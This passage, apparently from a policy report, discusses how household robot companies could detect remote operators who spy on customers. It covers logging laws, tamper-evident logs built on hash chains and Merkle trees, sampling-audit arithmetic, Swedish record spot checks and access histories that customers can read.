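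Both proposals mainly concern decisions the machine makes. A recorder built for that purpose might store that the arm moved left at 2:14 because a command arrived, but not who sent the command or what was on that person's display. For operator abuse, the closer aviation comparison is the cockpit voice recorder, which records the crew.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, imposes similar logging duties. Machinery must collect evidence of legitimate or illegitimate interventions in its safety-relevant software. The log of interventions and of safety-software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. For machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy, the manufacturer must also enable recording of safety-related decisions and keep that data for one year. Both logs exist only to prove conformity to a national authority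 that asks for them. A customer who suspects spying could not count on them, and they need not contain any video.

The regulation may not cover a home humanoid. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment directives, and the exclusion normally applies to robot vacuum cleaners. It is debatable whether a machine that folds laundry, carries boxes and opens doors is a household appliance.

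The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant. It covers products with digital elements and the remote data processing they need to work, which plausibly includes an operator platform. These products must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access to data, services or functions and any changes to them. A remote connection to the robot's cameras seems to qualify. The requirement applies from 11 December 2027, and a robot put on the market before then is exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies it after that date. The act doesn't set a retention period for these records or require anyone to read them. It also requires an opt-out for the user, so a customer concerned about privacy could turn off the records that would show who connected. Neither EU law applies to Tau while it operates only in San Francisco.

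China is at an earlier stage. Its industry ministry, MIIT, asked for comments between 3 and 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards, including one on the ethical design of humanoids, in *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026). This is a proposal to write a standard, not a finished or binding text, according to unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026). Drafting is due to take 18 months, according to ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026), so a final version is unlikely before mid-2028, and there is no date of application yet.

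The planned ethics standard would require informed consent, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted biometric data and deletion within set time limits, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Depending on their length, the deletion limits could reduce how long session recordings are kept. ABC Color adds that the wider package covers "sistemas de registro", which could mean either recording systems or registration. None of these accounts mentions a duty to log operator sessions. The standard would also cover accountability and give each robot what Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) calls a unique, tamper-proof identifier. This would identify the robot in a log, but not the person steering it.

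## Logs that show when they have been altered

Suppose that in the laundry session described earlier, the operator himself turned the blur off at 2:11 and back on at 2:13, and the event log recorded both changes. He has a reason to want those entries gone, and he may be friends with the database administrator. An administrator can usually edit any row, and an ordinary database may show no sign afterwards that the entries existed. Prosecutors have brought cases against administrators for interfering with logs.

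In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) treat whoever runs the log as untrusted. They aim to make tampering detectable rather than impossible. Some vendors promise more. Flock, which makes licence-plate cameras, claims that its logs cannot be changed.

Little of the research on tamper-evident logs concerns robots. Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, lists tamper-resistant logs among the main security needs of teleoperated machines, but finds little work on audit logs that also protect privacy. The methods below come from work on servers, electronic wallets and websites, but they work the same way whatever the log entries describe.

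### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any file, from a single log entry to an hour of video, into a short number of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one letter produces a hash that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A company can put the hash of each session's video into the event log, and if somebody later cuts 20 seconds from the video, it will no longer match the logged hash.

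An administrator who edits the video can of course replace the hash as well. A hash chain makes this harder by tying the entries together. The software hashes the first entry, then hashes the second entry together with the first result, and so on. If D₁, D₂, D₃ are the entries and H is the hash function, the chain values are

Y₁ = H(D₁), Y₂ = H(Y₁, D₂), Y₃ = H(Y₂, D₃).

Each chain value depends on every entry before it. If the administrator deletes the 2:11 entry, every later value changes, and an auditor who wrote down last night's final value will find that the log no longer produces it.

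If nobody outside has recorded a chain value, the chain gives no protection. The administrator can delete the entry and recompute everything after it, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second for a day's log. To protect the log, the chain has to depend on something he doesn't have, such as a secret key, or somebody has to keep a copy of a chain value where he can't reach it.

### Keys that the machine erases

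In 1998 Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a way to secure logs with a secret key on a machine that an attacker might later take over, such as an electronic wallet. The machine starts with a key, A₀, that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere, and after each entry it does three things.

1. It uses the current key to compute a check value over the latest link of the hash chain. Nobody can produce the right check value without the key.
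2. It hashes the key to make the next one, so A₁ = H(A₀), A₂ = H(A₁), and so on.
3. It permanently erases the old key.

A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so somebody who breaks into the logging machine after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but can't work back to any earlier key. He can delete old entries, but he can't write convincing replacements. The trusted machine still has A₀, so it can compute every key in turn and check the whole log. When the log closes, the logging machine writes a final entry and erases its last key, which stops an attacker from cutting the log short and adding a false ending. Cryptographers call this protection of earlier entries forward security, which Bellare and Yee formalize in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001).

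The method suits the robot's own log. An operator who broke into the robot's software at 2:20 could not rewrite its record of 2:11, but he could make the robot log whatever he wanted from then on. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge this limit and add that a careful attacker might log a fake break-in hours after the real one.

They also say their method is only worth using when the machine lacks a fast, reliable and secure connection to the trusted one. A machine with such a connection can simply send each entry away as it is written. A robot under remote control must have a fairly good connection throughout the session, so it could send its entries to an outside party immediately. The erased keys would then matter mainly for entries the robot stores while the network is down.

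The method is much weaker against the company's own administrators. Somebody has to hold A₀, and anyone who does can compute every later key and forge any entry. The keys therefore give no protection against someone who runs both the log and the trusted machine.

### A tree of eight sessions

Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that an old entry belongs to the chain, the company has to supply every link from that entry to the latest value. Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving a random event in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with a chain. Their alternative, which uses a structure called a Merkle tree, needs about 3 KB. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, uses nearly the same tree for public logs of website certificates, the files that let a browser check a site's identity. They note that it would work for any kind of data.

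A Merkle tree hashes each log entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until one number is left. Suppose a log has one entry per session, six from yesterday and two from today, and the entries hash to 14, 52, 38, 71, 90, 27, 65 and 43. Real hashes are too long to combine by hand, so this example uses a toy rule: multiply the left number by 3 and the right number by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits.

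| Sessions covered | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 × 14 + 7 × 52 = 406 | 06 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 × 38 + 7 × 71 = 611 | 11 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 × 90 + 7 × 27 = 459 | 59 |
| 7 and 8 | 3 × 65 + 7 × 43 = 496 | 96 |
| 1 to 4 | 3 × 06 + 7 × 11 = 95 | 95 |
| 5 to 8 | 3 × 59 + 7 × 96 = 849 | 49 |
| 1 to 8 (today's tree head) | 3 × 95 + 7 × 49 = 628 | 28 |
| 1 to 6 (yesterday's tree head) | 3 × 95 + 7 × 59 = 698 | 98 |

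The number that covers the whole log is called the *tree head*. The company signs it, together with the time and the number of entries, and gives the signed record to people outside the company.

The customer whose robot ran session 3 can now check that the log includes her session. She hashes her entry and gets 38. The company sends her three numbers, 71, 06 and 49. She combines 38 with 71 to get 11, then 06 with 11 to get 95, then 95 with 49 to get 28, which matches the tree head. If somebody had changed her entry so that it hashed to 39, the same steps would have ended at 91.

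She has done this without seeing anyone else's entry, but she has received the hash of the entry for session 4, which is next to hers in the log. If that entry contains only a robot, an operator and a time, she could hash every plausible combination until one gives 71. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

An auditor who kept yesterday's tree head, 98, can check that nobody has rewritten yesterday's sessions. The company sends 95, 59 and 96. The auditor combines 95 with 59 and gets 98, which matches yesterday's head. He then combines 59 with 96 to get 49, and 95 with 49 to get 28, today's head. Both calculations use the same 95 and 59, which together cover the first six sessions, so those sessions are the same in both logs and today's log only adds to yesterday's. If somebody had altered session 3 overnight, the 95 would have become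 16, and the auditor could no longer have got 98 from it.

If a hash had only a hundred possible results, a forger could easily find false numbers that produce the same one. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible results, too many for such a search to be feasible. Certificate logs also mark single entries and pairs of hashes differently before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

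### Proofs for a year of sessions

At 50 events a session, the example fleet logs 120,000 events a day, or about 44 million a year. Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold, so 26 levels are enough for 67 million. The company can therefore prove that the year's log includes a given event by sending at most 26 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 832 bytes, compared with about 4.4 GB for the whole log. It may need one more hash to prove that one version of the log extends another.

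Tamper-evident logging also takes little computing power. Crosby and Wallach logged 1,750 events a second on a single processor core in 2009, while the example fleet averages 1.4. Their slides for the same work give a rate of more than 8,000 audits a second. At that rate, the company could answer one query about each of the day's 2,400 sessions in less than a second in total.

A customer may ask the company to delete old entries, but the tree seems to depend on all of them. Crosby and Wallach solve this by attaching extra information to each entry and carrying it up the tree. For example, each entry could carry the date until which the company must keep it, and each point above could carry the latest date among the entries below. After that date, the company can remove those entries and keep only the point above them. The tree head stays the same, and an auditor can confirm that the company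 removed nothing early.

### Who should hold the tree heads

A dishonest company could keep two logs. It might show the customer the true one, with tree head 28, and show an investigator the one with the altered session 3, with tree head 91. Each log is consistent with its own head, so every proof succeeds. The customer and the investigator can discover the deception only by comparing heads. They would then have two different heads that the company signed for the same eight sessions, which it would find hard to explain.

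Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cannot rule this out, so users have to trust each log to some extent. They mention "gossip", in which users compare the heads they have received, but don't define it. Crosby and Wallach's design requires at least one auditor whom the company can't corrupt, and enough communication between auditors and users that somebody checks every head.

The robot is a convenient place to store heads because it already contacts the company at every session. It could reject a remote connection until the company proves that its log still extends the last version the robot recorded. But the company writes the robot's software, and an engineer who can send it an update can also remove the check. The customer's app has the same weakness, although the customer can keep copies elsewhere, for example if the app emails her each head. Even an app that works correctly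 can't detect that the company is giving investigators a different log, as long as the company gives the app the same false log every time.

An independent witness, such as an accounting firm, a consumer group or a regulator, closes most of this gap. The witness keeps the latest head and countersigns a new one only after checking that the company has added entries to the log without altering earlier ones. Robots and apps then accept only countersigned heads. To maintain two logs, the company would need the witness to sign two conflicting heads, which an honest witness would refuse to do.

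The witness wouldn't need to see any log entries, so a careless witness would have no customer data to leak. One head with its proof takes less than a kilobyte, so a year of hourly heads would fit in 8 MB. The company would presumably choose and pay the witness, a weakness that financial auditing shares. The company could reduce this weakness by appointing three witnesses and having robots require signatures from any two.

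An administrator can still change entries freely until the next head leaves the company. If the witness gets a head only at midnight, the administrator has almost ten hours to remove the 2:11 entry. Hourly heads would leave less than an hour. Certificate logs use receipts to cover the delay. When a log accepts a certificate, it immediately returns a signed timestamp that commits it to adding the certificate within a fixed time. A robot could require the same kind of receipt for each connection. If the entry later turned out to be missing, the receipt would prove that the company had accepted it.

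### The robot's own signature

These checks don't expose a connection that the company never logged, such as one made through a maintenance tool. The tree contains only logged entries, so every proof still succeeds when a connection is missing.

The robot's own log may still show the connection, and a signature would make that record harder to forge. The company could fit the robot at the factory with a chip holding a private key that is hard to copy. Each time somebody connects, the robot would sign a short statement giving the time, the account, the amount of video it sent and a running number. It would send the statement to the company and, over the home network, to the customer's phone. If the phone has statements 417 and 419 but not 418, a connection is unaccounted for. If the phone has 418 but the company's log doesn't, the company has to explain why.

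The two logs can also protect each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines exchange their latest chain values and write them into each other's logs. An administrator who rewrote an old entry on the company's server would change every later chain value in that log. If the server had exchanged values with every robot it contacted, each robot that had connected since the date of that entry would hold a value that no longer matched. The administrator might be able to alter one robot's log to match, but probably not hundreds of them in other people's homes.

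The weak point is again that the company makes the robot. The signature proves that the statement came from the chip, but software that is faulty or designed to deceive could connect the camera without having the chip sign anything. To detect this, the customer needs a check that the company didn't build, and her home router may provide one. Half an hour of video at 3 megabits a second is about 675 MB of uploaded data, which many routers would show as traffic from the robot. The check would be rough, since a robot may also upload video for training when no operator is watching.

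### Write-once storage and separate duties

Companies used simpler ways to protect logs long before Merkle trees, and these still help. Control AU-9 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency, covers protecting logs from unauthorised access, changes and deletion. Its optional additions include write-once discs, storage on a separate machine, cryptographic protection, and limits on who may manage the logging. Open Security Architecture, a website that catalogues such controls, lists separate storage and cryptographic protection only for high-impact systems, and limits on log managers for both moderate-impact and high-impact systems. It does not list write-once discs for any level. Private robot companies are not generally required to follow any of this.

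Write-once storage is meant to prevent changes, not just reveal them. A year of the example fleet's event log would just fit on one 4.7 GB recordable DVD. Each day, however, the fleet's video would fill about 65 Blu-ray discs of 25 GB, so the company would have to store it on larger systems that imitate a write-once disc. Crosby and Wallach object that the security of commercial write-only appliances depends on their working correctly, whereas a tree lets outsiders check. Even a real disc protects an entry only after the company has written it, and somebody can still lose the disc or substitute another. A tree head held outside the company would expose the substitution.

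Write-once storage also conflicts with the customer's right to have video deleted, because nobody can erase half an hour of video from a write-once disc. Destroying the session's encryption key, as described earlier, would still make the video unreadable, provided the key isn't on the disc too.

Separation of duties means that the people whose work appears in the log don't control it. NIST warns that someone with privileged access who is also being audited may block the audit or change its records. In the example fleet, the operators' manager should therefore not be able to edit the log, and the log's administrator should not run sessions or report to that manager. This requires enough staff, and at a company as small as Tau, the same engineer may well look after the robots, the servers and the log. Sending a tree head to an outside witness every hour would be easier for such a company than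 hiring another administrator.

Even with separated duties and write-once discs, an operator can still say that the company invented an entry about him. Control AU-10, non-repudiation, addresses this by requiring "irrefutable evidence" that a particular person performed an action, in the wording of The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 LOW*. The operator could, for example, sign the start of each session with a hardware key that he keeps and the company can't copy. The company then couldn't forge his sign-in, which protects an honest operator against a colleague who wants to blame him. "Irrefutable" is too strong, though, because a signature doesn't show who was wearing the headset.

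### What an intact log leaves open

A valid proof shows that the entry has not changed since the company logged it, but does not show that the entry was true. If a support engineer gives "connection fault" as his reason for opening a camera when he only wanted to look, the tree preserves that false reason and the proof is still valid.

A failed proof shows that the log has changed, but not who changed it or why. If a disk fails on Thursday and the company restores Wednesday's backup, Thursday's entries disappear and the next proof fails, just as it would if somebody had deleted them on purpose. The witness should ask for an explanation and for any other copies, such as the robots' signed statements, before treating the failure as a cover-up. Without another copy, nobody can recover the missing entries.

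The hash of a deleted video remains in the log, but nobody can reconstruct the video from those 32 bytes. The hash is useful only if a copy of the video turns up. Suppose an operator's former flatmate finds a file on a shared computer and gives it to the customer. If the file's hash matches the one in the log, the file is an exact copy of the company's recording. If somebody has compressed or trimmed the file, the hashes won't match, even though the footage may be genuine.

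Most importantly, someone has to examine the logs. Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering can't be detected if nobody does. A witness can check the proofs automatically, but it doesn't read the entries, so it can't detect abuse recorded in them. ADT's technician didn't need to tamper with anything, so a Merkle tree would have protected the evidence against him but wouldn't have helped anyone discover him sooner.

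## Reviewing a sample of sessions

A sampling audit, in which people watch only a small share of sessions, has a fair chance of catching an operator who abuses sessions week after week, but very little chance of catching one who does it once.

### The chance of catching an operator

Let p be the share of sessions that reviewers watch, h their hit rate, and k the number of sessions an operator has abused. The company catches a given abusive session only if the session falls in the sample, which has probability p, and the reviewer then recognises the abuse, which has probability h. The chance of both is ph, so the chance of missing that session is 1 − ph. To escape altogether, the operator has to escape k times in a row, which has probability (1 − ph)ᵏ. The chance that the company catches him at least once is therefore

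1 − (1 − ph)ᵏ.

Suppose reviewers watch 2 per cent of sessions and recognise 70 per cent of the abuse in them. Then ph is 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014, so a single abusive session has a 1.4 per cent chance of being detected. The chance of detecting at least one is 13 per cent after ten abusive sessions and 51 per cent after fifty. On average, an operator is caught after 1/0.014, or about 71, abusive sessions, which takes 14 weeks at one per working day. One in ten operators would still be undetected after 163 sessions, or nearly eight months.

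| Share reviewed | Sessions a day | Hours of video a day | Chance of a catch in 10 abusive sessions | Chance in 50 | Average number up to the first catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 24 | 12 | 7% | 30% | 143 |
| 2% | 48 | 24 | 13% | 51% | 71 |
| 5% | 120 | 60 | 30% | 83% | 29 |
| 10% | 240 | 120 | 52% | 97% | 14 |

A 2 per cent sample would require three reviewers to watch video for eight hours each without a break. The company would realistically need at least four, since reviewers also have to rest, write notes and ask operators for explanations.

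The formula describes one operator. If fifty operators each abuse one session, the company still has a 51 per cent chance of catching at least one, but nearly all of them will go undetected.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that every session is equally likely to be selected, whatever the operator does in it. This assumption fails if reviewers tend to skip night shifts, or if an operator can find out which sessions reviewers will watch. The formula also counts an abusive session as caught once a reviewer recognises the abuse, but somebody still has to act on the finding, and Ring's supervisor was slow to do so.

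The formula also treats all abuse as equally easy to recognise. If reviewers always notice the abuse of 70 per cent of abusive operators, but never notice the other 30 per cent, who only read letters at the edge of the picture, the average hit rate is still 70 per cent. After 200 abusive sessions each, the formula gives a 94 per cent chance of a catch, but the company would have caught only 69 per cent of these operators. Watching more video could not raise that figure above 70 per cent, because reviewers would still miss the operators who read letters.

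### What a slow queue costs

Reviewers may not get to a session until weeks after it took place. If their queue is 20 working days long and an operator abuses one session per working day, he will abuse about 20 more before anyone watches the one that exposes him. This raises the average number of sessions he abuses before he is caught from 71 to 91. If he abuses all 12 of his daily sessions, the queue adds 240 abused sessions.

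The delay matters more when the company reviews a larger share of sessions. If it reviews 10 per cent, an operator who commits abuse once a day has an average of 14 abusive sessions, up to and including the first one caught, so a 20-day queue more than doubles the total. Even at 2 per cent, cutting the queue from 20 days to one would prevent as much abuse by this operator as raising the daily sample from 48 sessions to about 65. Ten temporary reviewers could clear the backlog of 960 sessions, or 480 hours of video, in six working days, whereas the larger sample would need about one extra permanent reviewer.

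Real delays can be far longer than 20 days. An internal inspection at a Finnish public care authority found that an employee had viewed 44 people's records without a valid reason between January and March 2025 (Kymenlaakson hyvinvointialue, *Hyvinvointialueen sisäisessä tarkastuksessa kävi ilmi tietosuojarikkomus*, 2026). The authority announced this in February 2026, at least ten months after the last viewing, though it may have known for part of that time. It was the authority's third serious case in half a year, and it had increased its monitoring after the first two, partly through spot checks.

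### Which sessions to watch

The simplest design is to draw sessions purely at random, which also lets the company estimate how much abuse there is. Over 90 days, reviewers at the example fleet would watch 4,320 sessions. If they recognise abuse in five, and they catch 70 per cent of the abusive sessions they watch, about seven of the 4,320 were probably abusive, which suggests four a day across the fleet. With so few cases, the true number could easily be anywhere from one to nine a day.

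A purely random draw spreads reviews unevenly. A full-time operator runs 60 sessions in a five-day week and has a 30 per cent chance that reviewers watch none of them. The company could guarantee everyone one review a week, which would take 200 of the 240 weekly reviews. But if an operator learned that his guaranteed review was over, he would know that only the 40 random reviews remained, and that the chance of review for each session had fallen from 2 per cent to a third of 1 per cent. The company should therefore avoid giving feedback on the day of a review, and keep more than a token number of random reviews.

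Reviewing sessions after complaints takes little time, and a session that drew a complaint is more likely to show abuse than one picked at random. Customers notice too little for reviewers to rely on complaints alone, but a complaint, or any abuse that reviewers find, is a good reason to check the same operator's other recordings. If the operator abuses one of his 12 sessions each day, watching 50 of his stored sessions gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one more example. That takes 25 hours, about one day's work for the whole review team.

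The company could also weight its sample towards risky sessions, which people or software can pick out. Suppose customers allow the robot into their bedrooms in 240 of the 2,400 daily sessions, and half of all abuse happens in those 240. The table shows how many sessions an operator would abuse on average before being caught.

| How the company divides its 48 reviews | Bedroom sessions reviewed | Other sessions reviewed | Average up to the first catch | Average if the operator avoids bedroom sessions |
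|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely at random | 2% | 2% | 71 | 71 |
| Half to bedroom sessions | 10% | 1.1% | 26 | 129 |
| All to bedroom sessions | 20% | None | 14 | No catch |

Reviewing only bedroom sessions works best only while operators don't know or don't care how the company chooses which sessions to review. Once they work it out, they can commit abuse in the other 2,160 sessions without any risk of review.

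### Why some of the sample has to stay random

Economists and computer scientists study this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited time faces somebody who can adapt to the inspections. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) applies this model to a hospital that checks which patient records its employees open. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each record access and to a level of punishment. The employee knows both and chooses the violation that benefits him most. Punishment can also harm the hospital, because fearful employees may be less productive.

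If a violation is worth U to the employee when nobody audits it and A when somebody does, and the punishment is x, his expected gain is

p(A − x) + (1 − p)U.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator gains 3 from spying in a bedroom session and 1 from spying in any other. If a reviewer discovers the spying, the operator gains nothing from it and loses his job, which he values at 97. His expected gain falls to zero when the chance of discovery reaches 3/(3 + 97), or 3 per cent, in a bedroom session and 1/(1 + 97), or about 1 per cent, in any other. Blocki and colleagues assume that an auditor recognises every violation she audits. If reviewers recognise only 70 per cent, the company would have to review 4.3 per cent of bedroom sessions and 1.5 per cent of the rest. That comes to about 42 sessions a day, which the example fleet's team could manage.

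In the model's best solution, the auditor generally checks each target just often enough that the insider gains nothing by switching to it. She can ignore a target only if, even without audits, it would be no more attractive to him than his best alternative. A robot company will rarely know its operators' tastes well enough to judge this. ADT's technician chose homes by who lived in them, so a sample weighted by room could have missed him. This is a good reason to give every session some chance of review.

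Random review can still work if an insider knows the audit rate, as long as he can't predict which sessions will be selected. The company could tell operators that it reviews 2 per cent of sessions, but it should select them only after they end. It should also log the selection, so that a manager can't swap a friend's session for another without being noticed.

Later papers bring the model closer to a real workplace. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who can each check only some targets, such as managers who review only their own staff. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) covers organisations such as hospitals, whose systems raise far more alerts than staff can investigate. It also has the auditor randomise, because if staff always started with the most serious alerts and ran out of time, an insider could safely commit any violation that triggered only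 a minor one. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) considers many insiders with different motives and compares audit probabilities to tolls that redirect traffic. Similarly, a robot company that reviews bedroom sessions more heavily may just move some of the spying to living rooms.

The original model has two weaknesses for household robots. It assumes that outsiders, such as journalists or a government, eventually discover the violations that the audit misses, but nobody may ever discover that an operator lingered on a bank statement. It also assumes that insiders weigh their chances rationally, which an operator acting on impulse may not do. Experiments on how staff respond to audit rates are better evidence of how operators would behave.

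### Spot checks of Swedish patient records

Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare requires health care providers to carry out systematic, recurring spot checks of who has opened patient records, and to document the checks (Socialstyrelsen, 2016). An amendment in force since February 2026 also requires a check whenever somebody suspects unauthorised access (Socialstyrelsen, 2025). Neither version specifies what share of accesses to check. In the amendment, the Board advises providers to consider the number of authorised users, the amount of data, the conditions for granting access and the thoroughness of each check when deciding how often to check.

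*Systematic follow-ups of logs*, guidance from the Swedish privacy authority (IMY), also sets no number of log entries to check, because the quality of a check depends on more than how many entries it covers. It suggests choosing entries systematically, with some randomness. Reviewers might look at access at unusual hours, access to the records of children or well-known people, or a patient record that staff have opened very many times.

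Regional routines are more specific. Under Region Stockholm's *Gemensam rutin för åtkomstkontroll* (2025), software randomly selects users in every unit each month and collects the records they opened. Under Region Skåne's *Lathund Loggkontroll personal* (2026), the reviewer draws 10 users. If 10 users were drawn each month in a unit of 100, each would have a 28 per cent chance of going a whole year without review. Region Jämtland Härjedalen requires a monthly review of every unit, with approval by the unit's manager.

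Region Gotland combines random and risk-based selection. *Loggkontroll i TakeCare* (Österlin and Karlsson, 2023) describes software that picks random users each month and checks everything they opened against a list of criteria. Staff review only what the software flags. This saves a lot of reading, but reviewers never see abuse that the criteria miss, so the whole check detects a smaller share of abuse than reviewers detect in the entries they see. The region also requires targeted checks when abuse is suspected and recommends them when patients are public figures or the region's own staff.

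These checks select people and then examine what each of them did. This works well for event logs, because a reviewer can read a log entry in seconds and may notice a pattern, such as repeated visits to one customer. It works less well for video. With 48 reviews a day, reviewers for the example fleet could watch every session of only four operators, so an operator who abused six sessions a day would have a 2 per cent daily chance of discovery. Spreading the same reviews over the whole fleet would raise that chance to 8 per cent. A robot company could sensibly select operators for its log checks and individual sessions for its video reviews.

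It is unclear how much abuse the Swedish checks find, since national totals don't seem to be public. Region Skåne could presumably count its own cases, because it has reviewers register the result of each check. A legal duty also doesn't guarantee that anyone carries out the checks. Regionrevisorerna Region Stockholm's *Kontroll och hantering av skyddade personuppgifter* (2026), an audit focused on four psychiatric services, found no systematic checks that staff followed the routines for patients with protected identities, and some services didn't check at all. Those routines are separate from the log checks, but managers could neglect log checks in the same way.

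ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (2026) reports that British health organisations told the data-protection regulator of more than 300 cases of unauthorised access between January and mid-November 2026. The regulator has asked over 200 health leaders to assure it personally that their safeguards work. But Britain has no count of the accesses these organisations checked. Without that count, and without knowing how well they checked, nobody can tell whether the 300 reports reflect widespread snooping or good detection.

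### What reviewers miss

The hit rate of 70 per cent is an assumption, and a company could easily overestimate its own. Reviewing is tedious, and people tend to overlook things they rarely encounter. If 4 of the fleet's 2,400 daily sessions are abusive, a sample of 48 contains an abusive one about once every 12 days. If three reviewers split the sample evenly, each would see one roughly every seven or eight working weeks, after about 600 sessions without abuse.

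A reviewer may also speed up the video. At four times normal speed, a two-second look at a letter lasts half a second and is easier to miss. But at double speed the same team could watch 4 per cent of sessions instead of 2, and the company would catch more abuse as long as the hit rate stayed above 35 per cent.

Sometimes a reviewer sees abuse without recognizing it. In *Handbok för loggkontroll*, a guide for Region Jämtland Härjedalen, Eriksson explains that an employee of one clinic has no automatic right to read another clinic's records, but that a doctor on call for a whole specialty or a nurse giving telephone advice may need to. Reviewers therefore have to compare each access with the person's assignment. Someone reviewing robot video would need to see the customer's request and room permissions alongside the video. They would also need written rules on, for example, whether an operator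 may open a drawer to find out where the socks go.

The company can measure the reviewers' hit rate by staging violations. An employee operates a robot in a furnished test flat and reads a letter or opens a drawer without reason, and the company adds the recording to the reviewers' queue. Airports similarly insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that baggage screeners see. If reviewers find 35 of 50 staged violations, the estimated hit rate is 70 per cent, with a plausible range of about 56 to 81 per cent. If they review a 2 per cent sample of sessions, a hit rate in that range means it would take an average of between 62 and 89 abusive sessions for reviewers to catch one. At one staged session a day, the test takes ten working weeks and adds only half an hour to the daily workload.

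The staged sessions have to look like real ones. Reviewers will soon recognise a flat that appears every day, so the company needs several, perhaps including the homes of employees who volunteer. It should also vary how subtle the violations are, since a test in which operators only open drawers doesn't measure how well reviewers spot a glance at a bank card. Someone outside the review team should keep a dated list of the staged sessions, to protect the employee who acted in them and to stop a real offender from claiming that he was only taking part in a test.

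### Colleagues or outsiders as reviewers

Region Stockholm wants the first reviewer to work close to the staff under review, because that makes it easier to judge whether an access was reasonable. But a reviewer who knows the operator may be reluctant to report him. The region therefore has a second person countersign, and it appoints substitutes in case a reviewer is drawn for review. In Gotland, the countersigner is usually the unit's manager, who decides what to do about unjustified access. A manager has more authority than a colleague, but may want to avoid a scandal in the unit.

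An outside firm would have no personal ties to the operators, but the company paying it may prefer favourable findings. Its staff would know less about the work and might query many sessions in which the operator did nothing wrong. Using an outside firm would also mean more strangers seeing inside customers' homes. Hiding operators' names from internal reviewers would remove some of the bias towards colleagues at less cost, although reviewers in a small team might recognise a colleague's way of working.

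Having two people watch every sampled session is inefficient. If each independently recognises 70 per cent of abuse, together they recognise 91 per cent, but the same hours cover only half as many sessions. If that reduces the sample from 2 to 1 per cent of sessions, the chance of catching a given abusive session falls from 1.4 to 0.9 per cent. It makes more sense for outsiders to re-watch a small part of what the internal team has cleared. The company can also give both groups the same staged violations, some attributed to a popular colleague who has agreed to it. If the internal team misses the colleague's violations more often than the outsiders do, loyalty is a likely explanation.

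## Access histories that customers can read

An access history lets a customer compare the company's records with her own memory. She may already know whether an operator had a good reason for what he did, while a reviewer has to work it out from the booking and the video. She remembers whether she asked for help at 11:40 p.m., who was at home, and whether the robot had a connection fault on Tuesday, when a support engineer gave that as his reason for opening its camera.

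In Estonia, a woman looking at a similar history of her government data noticed by chance that somebody at the Patent Office had looked up her property in the land register 24 times in just over a week, according to dv.ee's *Чиновник просматривал данные посторонних людей* (2026). She had never dealt with the office, and it opened an investigation after she asked for an explanation. An auditor at the land register might have seen the lookups as one government body's ordinary use of another's database.

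Customers are worse at judging technical entries. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* explains that Estonians who haven't had an appointment for some time may still find doctors listed as having viewed their data. Unlawful automatic queries between state computer systems had produced such entries, so people were right to be puzzled, but anyone who accused the doctor would have been wrong.

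### What an entry should show

For the laundry session described earlier, a useful history might contain these lines.

| Entry | What the customer may know |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 to 2:27 p.m.: operator K7 connected | Whether she was expecting anyone |
| Booked at 9:12 a.m. from Maria's phone | Whether Maria made the booking |
| Purpose: fold laundry | Whether the laundry is folded |
| Rooms: living room, and bedroom for 40 seconds from 2:20 | Who was in the bedroom |
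| Blur off from 2:11 to 2:13, switched off by the operator | Whether anybody agreed to that |
| Video stored for 90 days, no sound | Whether it shows anything she wants deleted |
| Thursday, 4:40 p.m.: support employee S3 watched six minutes of the video, giving "customer complaint" as the reason | Whether she complained |

It is easy to forget to include views of stored recordings in an access history. The Ring employee watched stored recordings, so a history that listed only live sessions would not have shown that access.

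The history should state each purpose in plain words, specifically enough for the customer to contradict it. "Service access" could describe almost anything, while "tested the left wrist camera after it froze" is a claim she may be able to check. In *Understanding Patients' Experiences of Digital Ethics in a Digitalised Healthcare System* (2026), an interview study, a patient recalls seeing that a health worker other than their dietitian had opened their old reports. The patient couldn't tell why and felt uncomfortable. An entry like that worries patients even when the access was proper, and it doesn't help them recognise improper access. The history should also separate people who watched video from software that processed it, since the Estonian entries show how easily readers confuse the two.

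### A list, a notice or a replay

A list of past sessions costs the company almost nothing, but the customer has to remember that it exists. By the time she opens it, she may have forgotten whether the robot was working on the days it covers.

The customer gets a notice on her phone when the operator connects, while she can still stop the session. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* (2026) proposes medical records that patients carry on a card, with stricter control over access. The patient's phone shows who is asking, from which hospital and for what information, and she approves or denies the request on the spot. The system logs every attempt, including the ones she denies.

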